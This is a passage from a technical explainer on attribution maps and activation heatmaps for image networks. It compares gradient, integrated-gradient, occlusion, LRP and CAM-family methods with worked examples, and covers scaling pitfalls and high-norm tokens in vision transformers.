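The default labels in ResNet18's lowest range mean only that no concept in the dataset matched the range better than common colours did. This is consistent with weak activations being mostly noise that barely affects the network's decisions, in which case little is lost by ignoring them. But a range that responds slightly to hundreds of things would get the same label, and so might one that responds to a single thing nobody had labelled.

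La Rosa and colleagues tested whether weak activations affect the output by masking the activations in one range at a time and counting how often the network changed its prediction. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%.

The weak activations clearly affect the network's predictions, but the test exaggerates their importance if the percentages are read as a comparison of single activations. The lower ranges probably contain far more activations than the top 0.5%, so each one matters much less. A changed prediction is also not necessarily worse. A useful control would remove the same total amount of activation at random from the whole range.

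Weak activations can add up because ResNet18, like InceptionV1, averages each channel of its last layer over all positions before computing the logits. An activation of 2 at twenty positions therefore contributes as much as a single activation of 40. A channel's weak activations help to tell photographs apart if their total varies with the content of the photograph, whereas a total that is the same in every photograph only shifts the logits by a constant.

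The top 0.5% of positions may supply only a small part of a unit's total activation. If a channel's activations follow an exponential distribution and it fires at 11% of positions, as 3b:379 does, the top 0.5% supply about 19% of the total. If it fires at half of all positions, they supply about 6%.

Similarly, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. It also found that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the strongest examples and cannot be reliably predicted from them. This is evidence against the idea that all activations below the highest range are noise, though those very close to zero could still be.

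They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of giving it one name, and they test the description by using it to predict activations on new images. For the East Africa neuron, the sum might weight faces lightly and flags heavily. The predicted response would then be weak for a face, strong for a flag, and slightly stronger for a photograph containing both.

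## Computing an attribution map

A name or a weighted sum of concepts describes what a unit does over many images. An attribution map concerns a single image, and two people can get very different maps from the same photograph and the same network, because the calculation involves four choices:

1. The target is the number to explain, such as the logit for "labrador" or the pre-activation of a hidden unit.
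2. The layer is where the credit goes, which can be the pixels or the activations of a hidden layer.
3. The method is the rule for dividing the credit.
4. The baseline is the input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. Some methods don't need one.

The network then processes the image, and most methods compute gradients with one or more backward passes. The last step scales the results and turns them into colours, which often hides how large they were.

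### Choosing the target

The usual target is a logit, since a probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes. But *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes a problem with logits. Suppose one channel in the last layer responds to grass, and someone adds 3 to its weight for every class. All the logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, yet a map for any class now marks the grass more strongly.

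Nothing in training on probabilities favours such a shift, so it is unclear how much this matters in real networks. Oh and Noh train a second set of output weights, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, and compute the map from those. The map then explains the new classifier, which did not make the original prediction. A simpler remedy is to use the difference between two logits as the target, which cancels out anything that raises both equally. This also fits the kind of question people often ask, such as why the network chose "labrador" over "golden retriever".

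For a hidden channel, the target can be its value at one position or the sum of its values over all positions. The pre-activation is usually a better target than the activation because, as in activation maximisation, the activation of an inactive unit has a gradient of zero, which would leave the map blank.

### The gradient, and the gradient times the activation

The simplest map shows the gradient of the target with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the target would change if that pixel changed slightly. Each pixel has three colour values, and Simonyan and colleagues displayed the largest of the three absolute gradients. Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the target.

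Gradient maps look noisy. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each, and averages the maps. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the usual settings as about 50 copies, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

Sensitivity is different from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital from two investments:

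C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound returns far more in the second investment. But if the person has put 1,000 pounds into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 pounds to the total and the second only 100.

To estimate contributions, one multiplies each input by its gradient. The same calculation works for a hidden activation a and a target f:

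contribution of a ≈ a · ∂f/∂a

Multiplying an activation a by the slope of f with respect to a estimates how much f would fall if a dropped to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the estimate is exact. In a network it can be far too high or far too low. Suppose f = 2 · ReLU(a − 5) and a = 6. Then f is 2 and its slope is 2, so the estimate is 12, although removing a would lower f by only 2.

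### Saturation and integrated gradients

The opposite error occurs when a response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0, so both methods give x no credit, although f would be 0 if x were 0. Something similar can happen when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for a class, since a slight change to any part of it may not change the class score.

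Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline x′ and the real input x. For input i it computes

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full output.

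With several inputs, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This is because each small step along the line changes f by the sum of each input's change times its gradient, and these changes add up to the total change in f. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. If the target is a logit, a region whose attributions total 0.5 contributed 0.5 to the logit's change from its baseline value.

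In practice, software computes the gradient at a limited number of points. With 20 evenly spaced points in the example, nine lie below x = 1. If the software treats the slope at the corner as zero, which is common, the result is 2 × 9/20 = 0.9. With 300 points it is 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking this for each map. The check takes little computation, but it only tests the accuracy of the sum, so a map with an unsuitable baseline can still pass.

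### What the baseline does

If the baseline in the example is 1 instead of 0, the attribution falls from 1 to 0, because f(2) and f(1) are the same. Neither value is wrong, because each is measured against a different baseline.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline. They say the baseline should score near zero and contain no signal. Random noise also meets these conditions, but black may give cleaner edges. The line from black to a photograph consists of copies of the photograph at increasing brightness, so the method measures which pixels raise the score as the picture brightens.

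With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for any pixel that is already black, so that pixel gets no credit however much the network relies on it. A map for a photograph of a black cat could leave out most of the cat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the photograph, the average training image, and many training images used as separate baselines, with the results averaged. The average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, so using it as the baseline denies credit to grey pixels instead of black ones.

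The path from the baseline also matters, because different paths can divide the same total differently among the inputs. Suppose the target is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Along the straight line from (0, 0), the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, brings in one input at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line partly because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but they admit that the choice between the two methods is somewhat subjective.

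### Occlusion

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus carried out with their grey square, avoids gradients altogether. The contribution of a patch is how far the target falls when one covers it:

contribution of a patch = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

Occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the image, so it is the easiest method to interpret. However, it needs a separate run of the network for each position of the occluding square. Moving the square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes about 784 runs, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

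The result also depends on the size of the patch. When Ancona and colleagues covered a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject. Redundant evidence is one likely reason. An example is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with both inputs at 1, as if either of a dog's ears were enough to identify it. Covering one ear changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, but covering both lowers f from 1 to 0. A grey square can also create shapes that were absent from the training data, and these may lower the score.

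### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value, called its relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each of those units passes its share further down until all of it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In their basic rule, unit k passes its relevance R_k to an input i in proportion to what that input contributed:

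share of i = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the input's activation and w_ik is the weight from i to k. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to its pre-activation of 3. They receive 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2, which again add up to 6. The second input gets negative relevance because it lowered the pre-activation.

The rule divides by zero when the contributions cancel, so practical versions add a small number ε to the denominator. Versions also differ in how they treat biases and negative weights. Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function but get different LRP attributions, whereas Sarpong and Commey list LRP as independent of implementation under its standard rules. Both can be right if they are describing different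 rules, which may explain the disagreement. Ancona and colleagues prove that, in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the ε-rule with biases included in the denominator gives the same result as gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

The same proof means that the ε-rule has the saturation problem. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the hidden unit outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the bias and none to x. Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that LRP avoids this problem therefore can't hold for the ε-rule. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares every unit with its value on a baseline, gives x an attribution of 1.

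The table below applies each method to the examples so far, always with a baseline of zero.

| Method | What it measures | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | Smaller of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a slight change | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input, or LRP with the ε-rule | effect of removal if the slope stayed the same | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
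| Occlusion, one input at a time | effect of removing this input alone | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | share of the rise from the baseline | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

In the last column, the occlusion values add up to 2 although the output is 1, because removing either input reduces the output to 0.

LRP maps for different classes can be hard to tell apart. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) computed maps in three networks, including GoogLeNet, for the three most likely classes and ten others chosen at random. For each photograph, the maps were almost identical across classes. They attribute this to the ReLUs and max-pooling steps, which let relevance through along the same paths whatever the class. Their choice of rule probably contributed, because it ignored negative weights in every layer after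 the first and so left out much of the evidence against a class.

They fix this by subtracting a second map that starts with the same amount of relevance but divides it among all the other classes. If one pixel gets 5 for "zebra" and 4.8 for the other classes, its final value is 0.2. A pixel that gets 2 and 0.5 ends up with 1.5, although its relevance for "zebra" was lower. They set negative differences to zero.

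### CAM and Grad-CAM

Methods that go all the way back to the pixels have to pass through every layer of the network. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2016, stops at the last convolutional layer. It works for networks such as InceptionV1, which average each channel over its grid and then compute the logits as weighted sums. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), w_k is the channel's weight for the class, b is the bias and Z is the number of positions, the logit is

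S = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) A_k(i, j)

Reversing the order of the sums gives

S = b + (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets is the map. It has one value per position, and the logit equals the average of these values plus the bias, so the attribution is exact.

The attribution map is exact only for positions in the last layer. In InceptionV1 this layer is a 7 by 7 grid, which the software enlarges to cover the photograph. According to Araujo and colleagues' receptive-field formula, each cell can respond to a patch up to 715 pixels wide, over three times the width of the image. The centre of that patch has the most influence, so the marked area is usually a reasonable guide to where the evidence is, but the evidence may lie outside it.

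CAM does not work for networks with a different ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore replaced the class weights with gradients:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) )

The first line averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel. The second adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence for the class and thought negative positions probably belonged to other classes. They recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaningful channels and spatial detail. The target can be any number with a gradient, such as the score for a word in a caption.

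### Why Grad-CAM can mark the wrong place

Averaging the gradient over positions loses no information if the gradient is the same at every position, as it is in the last layer of InceptionV1. Other networks give each position its own weight. Suppose one channel has a 2 by 2 grid, and the logit is the sum of each activation times its weight, with no bias. The gradient at each position is then that position's weight.

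| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The average gradient is (0 + 3 − 1 + 2)/4 = 1, so the Grad-CAM map is the same as the activation map. It is brightest at the top left, which has no effect on the logit, and next brightest at the bottom left, which lowers the logit.

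Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply the activation and gradient at each position before adding up the channels:

map(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) · ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

In the table, these values add up to 3, the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives each position's true contribution if it is applied to the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. The formula is the same as gradient times activation, summed over channels, so the new part is the proof and the argument against averaging.

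They compared the two methods on a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had altered to end in this way. Paid crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps and judged the Grad-CAM map bigger for most kinds of object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's map bigger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes marked the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. The researchers also report zero error for HiResCAM, but they measured error against the same products that define HiResCAM, so this result adds nothing to the proof.

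For unaltered versions of GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet, all three methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from a constant factor and the treatment of negative values. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to many published Grad-CAM maps. It does apply to networks such as VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers at the end, and HiResCAM has no guarantee for those networks either. *Saliency Maps* shows an example in which VGG-16 classifies an image of a dog behind a book as "greyhound". The gradient and SmoothGrad maps mark the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the book. The network may have used the book, or the averaging may have assigned importance to the wrong area, and the maps alone are not enough to tell which.

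### Attribution between hidden layers and to channels

All these methods can credit hidden activations instead of pixels, and the target can be a hidden unit instead of a logit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that crediting hidden activations is often more useful. A single pixel means little by itself, but a hidden channel may detect something recognisable, such as a floppy ear. One can then ask how much the floppy ear contributed to "labrador retriever".

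The article multiplies activation by gradient, which gives one value for each cell of the layer. Module 3b has 376,320 cells, so people usually sum the values. Summing over the channels at each position gives a spatial map, while summing over the positions in each channel gives channel attribution, which ranks the detectors but doesn't show where they fired.

Both sums can hide a lot. For example, the four HiResCAM values in the table add up to 3 for the channel, even though one position contributes −2. The article's compromise is to use matrix factorisation to group cells that tend to be active together. This reduces the layer to a few groups, each with its own channels and locations, but the groups fit only one image and must be recomputed for the next.

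Between adjacent layers, the calculation is exact if the target is the pre-activation. The gradient with respect to each input activation is its weight, so activation times gradient is that input's term in the weighted sum. The calculation may not be exact if the target is the activation after the ReLU. If two inputs contribute 30 and −40, the pre-activation is −10 and the activation is 0. The gradient of the activation is then also 0, so both inputs get an attribution of 0 even though together they explain why the unit is inactive.

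Across several layers, activation times gradient is only an estimate, since changing one activation can switch later ReLUs on or off. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that attribution may then depend on the path taken from the baseline. Its authors have found attribution to the output much more consistent from high-level features than from pixels, and they don't think path dependence dominates, though they give no measurements. Hamblin and colleagues later found something similar, with estimated contributions tracking the logit well except from very early layers. Conductance, which Sarpong and Commey describe as integrated gradients for hidden units, is an alternative that takes more computation. At each point between the baseline and the image, it multiplies the effect of the pixels on a hidden unit by the unit's effect on the target. The results for a whole layer add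 up to f(x) − f(x′).

For spatial maps, the article also alters the gradient of max pooling. If a pooling window contains activations of 9 and 10 and zeros elsewhere, the true gradient goes entirely to the 10. The altered version assigns 47% to the 9 and 53% to the 10. This makes the map smoother and perhaps more sensible, since the 9 would have been the maximum if the 10 had been slightly weaker. But the map no longer shows the network's true gradient, so anyone who publishes one should mention the change.

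### How the choice of layer affects the map

Earlier layers have finer grids and can give sharper maps, but those maps are often worse at locating objects. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) tested maps from different depths with the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a class's map falls on, or within 15 pixels of, a labelled object of that class. In a ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, but at most other layers it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image.

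Rebuffi and colleagues explain this in terms of class sensitivity. Channels in early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so a channel may fire equally on a cat and a dog in the same photo. The gradient could still distinguish the two animals, because later layers process the two positions differently, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions, so both get the same weight. The map for "tiger cat" then marks the dog as well. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each position have less of this problem.

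On the Pointing Game, activation times gradient scored 90.2% at its best single layer and only slightly more, 91.2%, when Rebuffi and colleagues combined its maps from several layers. The test gives a map credit for locating the object even when the network relied on the background. Its scores are good evidence that Grad-CAM maps become less specific to the class at early layers, but weaker evidence about which of the better methods most accurately shows what the network relied on.

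Rebuffi and colleagues also compared the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely class, using 1,000 photographs and VGG-16. For guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass backwards through ReLUs, the two maps were almost the same at every layer. For Grad-CAM and activation times gradient, they were negatively correlated, so places that supported one class tended to count against the other. Rebuffi and colleagues wanted a correlation near zero because they thought a map for an absent class should be uninformative. But a negative correlation seems reasonable if the target is a logit, because evidence for a corgi may well be evidence against a spider.

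### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers use each method, but recent papers give some indication. Oh and Noh call CAM and its extensions indispensable, and test CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and Layer-CAM. The last three differ mainly in how they weight the channels or positions. Sarpong and Commey describe integrated gradients as the most widely used method that follows a path from a baseline. They published in July 2026, but their literature search ended in April 2025, so they may have missed more recent changes.

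Two standard methods for transformers are relevance propagation, extended to the transformer's layers, and attention rollout. Attention rollout uses the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. It averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every patch draws only on itself, to account for information that bypasses attention, and then multiplies the tables for all layers together. This calculation doesn't use the logits, so it gives the same map for every class. The map can show where information may have flowed, but not why the network chose one class over another.

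## Reading strength in a map

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes grids of feature visualisations, in which each cell is a small image optimised for the activation vector at that position (the outputs of all the channels there). Optimisation makes every image as vivid as possible, which can hide differences in activation strength. A patch of blank sky that barely activated the layer can look as bold as a dog's face. A second version of the grid shows these differences by making the area of each cell proportional to the length of its activation vector.

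The length of the activation vector combines all the channels. A position where one channel has an activation of 10 and the rest have 0 gets a length of 10, and so does a position where 100 channels each have an activation of 1 and the rest have 0. A large cell means that the layer as a whole responded strongly, but perhaps no single channel did.

The same article separates the channels in what it calls a semantic dictionary, which lists the channels at one position in order of activation with a feature visualisation beside each. The reader sees a floppy ear or a patch of fur instead of a channel number. Ordering by raw activation can mislead, because a channel at 50 that often reaches 500 ranks above a channel at 30 that rarely exceeds 30, although the second response is more unusual. Each visualisation also stays the same however strongly its channel fired. For CLIP's East Africa neuron,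 whose medium activations seem to be mostly about ethnicity, a dictionary might well show a flag beside a photograph of a face.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extends the grid to a million photographs. It takes one activation vector from a random position in each, arranges the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, divides the plane into cells, and makes a picture of the average vector in each cell. The size of a cell can show how many vectors fell into it, but not how long they were, so a common weak response gets a larger cell than a rare strong one. The objective for drawing the pictures also puts extra weight on a vector's angle, which removes more information about strength. Averaging also reduces length when vectors point in different directions, so two vectors of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1.

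### Scaling each map separately

Most plotting software colours a heatmap by min-max scaling, which subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by the difference between its largest and smallest. Two activation maps of the same channel therefore both reach full red, even if one peaks at 2 and the other at 40. If the channel often reaches 50, a peak of 2 may well belong to its lowest activation range. La Rosa and colleagues found only default colour labels in that range for 93% of the ResNet18 units they examined, so the red patch may not signal anything specific.

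*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in CAM and related methods. One of the paper's networks distinguished cats from dogs with about 99% accuracy, yet its "dog" map for a photograph of a cat was brighter than its "dog" map for a correctly classified dog. Maps for pictures of neither animal also had bright regions.

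They recommend using one scale for the whole dataset. The software collects the map values for many images and finds P10 and P90, the values that 10% and 90% of them fall below. It then colours every map with the function

tanh(αx + β)

where x is the map value and the constants α and β depend on P10 and P90. The constants should apparently put P10 at 0.1 and P90 at 0.9. (The paper's formula for β has P10 and P90 swapped in its numerator, and gives −0.9 and −0.1 instead.) If P10 is 0 and P90 is 20, the peaks of 2 and 40 become 0.23 and 0.99. The function flattens out at the extremes but never cuts values off, so it can also take images with larger values than any in the dataset.

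To test the new scale, Li and colleagues added up the values in each map and correlated the totals with the logits. For Grad-CAM, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.995 on cats and dogs and from 0.89 to 0.999 on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a network that averages its last layer and then applies one set of weights, the unscaled values already add up to the logit, apart from the bias and a constant factor. The test mostly confirms that the new scale preserves this total, and a map could score well while highlighting the wrong places. A better scale also can't correct a bad map. On handwritten digits, Grad-CAM's correlation was −0.68 with the old scale and −0.81 with the new one, which Li and colleagues attribute to the way Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

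A simpler version divides every map by the same number. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, did this for networks that detect disease and damage in barley grains. They divided by the 99th percentile of the values in a set of maps rather than the maximum, because a single extreme pixel can set the maximum and make everything else look pale. Each attribution method needed its own number because the methods give values of very different sizes.

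*Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives some direct evidence that scaling each map separately is harmful. It maps where a network detects a concept, and compares 200 test images that contain the concept with 200 images of the same classes that don't. Separate scaling could look competitive on the images with the concept, but it substantially raised the values on the images without it. This is expected because min-max scaling gives every map a point of full brightness, whether or not the image contains the concept.

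A shared scale can also be too broad. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) sets its limits from all the channels of a layer and all the images on display, which lets people compare channels. But if the layer reaches 200, a channel that never exceeds 10 will never exceed 5% of full brightness. To see whether a unit's activation is high for that unit, one needs limits based on its activations on many images.

### Strong activation and strong effect

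A well-scaled activation map still doesn't show how much a response mattered. Take two positions in a hidden layer and a class logit as the target:

| Position | Activation | Gradient of the logit | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A is ten times as strong as B in the activation map, B is eight times as strong as A in the gradient map, and the two are almost equal in the map of the product. All three maps are correct, but they measure different things. The activation map shows that the network responded far more strongly at A, and the gradient map shows that a small increase in activation would raise the logit far more at B. The product map shows that the two positions contribute about equally to the present logit, to the extent that a linear estimate is accurate.

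*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the same distinction when it uses matrix factorisation to sort a layer's cells into a few groups. Factorising the activations gives groups that describe what the network detected, factorising the gradients gives groups that describe what would change its behaviour, and factorising the attributions gives groups that describe what caused its present behaviour.

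*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found that strong activation did not always come with a strong effect. Sharma trained a convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its last feature layer, a grid of 7 by 7 positions. For eight latents that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear or cabin windows, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated each one most and tried two interventions, blurring the image around the patch and setting the latent to zero inside the network.

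| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours (3 by 3) | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 region | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

A heatmap of one of these latents would have highlighted a part of the aircraft that the classification depended on, but the latent supplied very little of the evidence. Sharma thinks the evidence is spread over many latents and positions, which seems right. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because blurring a 3 by 3 region removes everything in up to 18% of the image, while changing one latent at one of the 49 positions the network averages over could hardly have had a large effect. The last row is a fairer comparison, and its effect is still small. Sharma also chose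 the eight latents by hand, so other latents may matter more.

How closely activation strength matches attribution strength varies between networks. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) maps the length of the activation vector at each position and compares it with Grad-CAM for two recent image networks. In MambaOut, both maps highlight the main object. In VMamba, the longest vectors often lie in the background, while Grad-CAM still highlights the object. Someone who checked only MambaOut might wrongly conclude that vector length can replace attribution and requires less computation.

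Li and colleagues provide some evidence that contribution is a good guide to which channels a network needs. They ranked the channels of an ImageNet classifier by their average contribution to the correct class. Accuracy was 70.6% with all the channels, 68.9% with only the top 25%, and 3.4% with only the other 75%. They did not report the same test with channels ranked by activation, which would have shown how much the choice of ranking matters.

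### Choosing example images by relevance

Researchers usually choose dataset examples for a channel by picking the images that activate it most, measured either by the sum of its activations over all positions or by its largest single activation. The sum favours images in which the feature appears many times, while the largest activation favours images in which it appears once and strongly, perhaps in a small corner where it is hard to spot.

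Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, propose relevance maximisation, which ranks images by how much the unit contributed to a chosen output. They compute the contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation. If R_i(x) is the relevance of a channel at position i for image x, the two scores are

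Σ_i R_i(x) and max_i R_i(x)

Suppose a channel responds to fur. A photograph of a fur coat gives it an activation of 40 but a relevance of only 0.2 for the class "dog", because later layers detect no other dog features. A photograph of a terrier gives it an activation of 15 and a relevance of 3. The two measures therefore rank the photographs in opposite orders.

Relevance depends on the chosen output, so one channel can have a different set of examples for each class, and these sets may show that the network uses the same detector in different ways. To show which part of each example mattered, Achtibat and colleagues run the relevance calculation backwards from the class, letting it pass only through the chosen channel, and then hide the parts of the image that receive little relevance.

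Examples chosen by relevance show how the network uses a unit rather than what makes it fire. Examples for the class "flag" would be a poor way to check whether a unit responds to ethnicity. The examples also depend on the propagation rule, including its failure on saturated responses. Like ordinary dataset examples, they come from the top of a ranking, so they leave out cases where the unit contributed a little to many predictions. Printing both the activation and the relevance under each example would be sensible, because an image with high relevance and moderate activation may well show something that the most activating images don't.

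### Negative values, thresholds and colours

Many displays discard evidence against a class. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The activation atlas for a single class shows contribution as opacity, so a cell that lowers the logit becomes as transparent as one that has no effect. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values, so a region that lowered the score by 5 looks the same as one that raised it by 5. It then scales every map to run from 0 to 1. The paper explains that the methods produce values on very different scales and that the benchmark should compare only their spatial patterns. That is a fair reason for rescaling, but it doesn't justify removing the sign.

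The sign can also disappear earlier, when the software combines the three colour values of each pixel. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways to do this. Take a pixel whose red, green and blue values have attributions of 3, −4 and 1:

| Pooling | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0 |
| Largest value | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 4 |
| Root mean square | 2.9 |

The pixel's net contribution is zero, yet three of the four maps would mark it as important.

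Maps that keep negative values need a colour scale with a fixed zero. If a map runs from −8 to 2, min-max scaling puts zero at 0.8, so places with no influence look nearly as red as the peak. Li and colleagues' function has a similar drawback. With P10 at −10 and P90 at 10, a contribution of zero becomes 0.66 and a contribution of −10 becomes 0.1, which looks positive. Tětková and colleagues use white for zero and different colours for negative and positive values, with equal limits on either side of zero. They chose red and green, which many colour-blind readers can't tell apart, so red and blue would be safer.

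A common way to threshold a map is to outline every position above half of the map's own maximum. This draws an outline on every photograph, including one where the channel peaks at 2. A threshold set from the whole dataset, such as the top 0.5% used in Network Dissection, can leave a photograph unmarked, which is the right result when the channel barely responded.

Filtering an activation atlas by rank also gives different results from filtering it by magnitude. One version of the atlas keeps only the activations that contribute more to the chosen class than to any other, so it retains some very weak contributions and can drop strong ones. For "snorkel", it can drop activations for fish, because they support other classes even more strongly. Filtering by the size of the contribution keeps them.

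### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, a few positions can have such large values that they spoil the whole map. The network keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured the length, or norm, of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. Most had norms below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as long as ordinary tokens. They tended to lie in background patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

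*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) reports that outlier tokens in a smaller DINOv2 model had an average norm of 523, compared with 57 for patches on objects and 54 for ordinary background. In a heatmap whose brightest colour stands for 523, objects appear at 11% of full brightness and background at 10%. Capping the scale at the 99th percentile may not help, because if more than 1% of the tokens are outliers, the 99th percentile is itself an outlier. The cap would then have to be lower, perhaps at the 95th percentile, with the outliers marked separately.

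Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position 42% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23% of the time from an outlier. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 17% accuracy from ordinary tokens and 79% from outliers. The network seems to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, so a bright spot in the sky doesn't mean that the network detected anything there.

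Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that these spots depend only loosely on the image beneath them. In one CLIP model, fewer than ten neurons produced the outliers. The researchers could move the outliers to any position, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart, by copying those neurons' highest activations to the chosen positions and setting those neurons to zero elsewhere.

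How common the problem appears depends partly on how it is measured. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found outliers in several small models, although Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the larger versions of DINOv2. They also found that attention maps and norm maps can disagree. In DINOv2-L, some patches received much of the class token's attention without having a high norm. Ma and colleagues, however, found very high norms in the same model for patches selected by attention. The results probably differ because Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms after the last block, where Ma and colleagues report a sharp drop, while Ma and colleagues measured them one block earlier. For some tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the top 2% of each model's tokens. Every model has outliers under this rule, even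 DINOv2-S, whose norm maps look clean, so a histogram of the norms is a better first check than a percentile.

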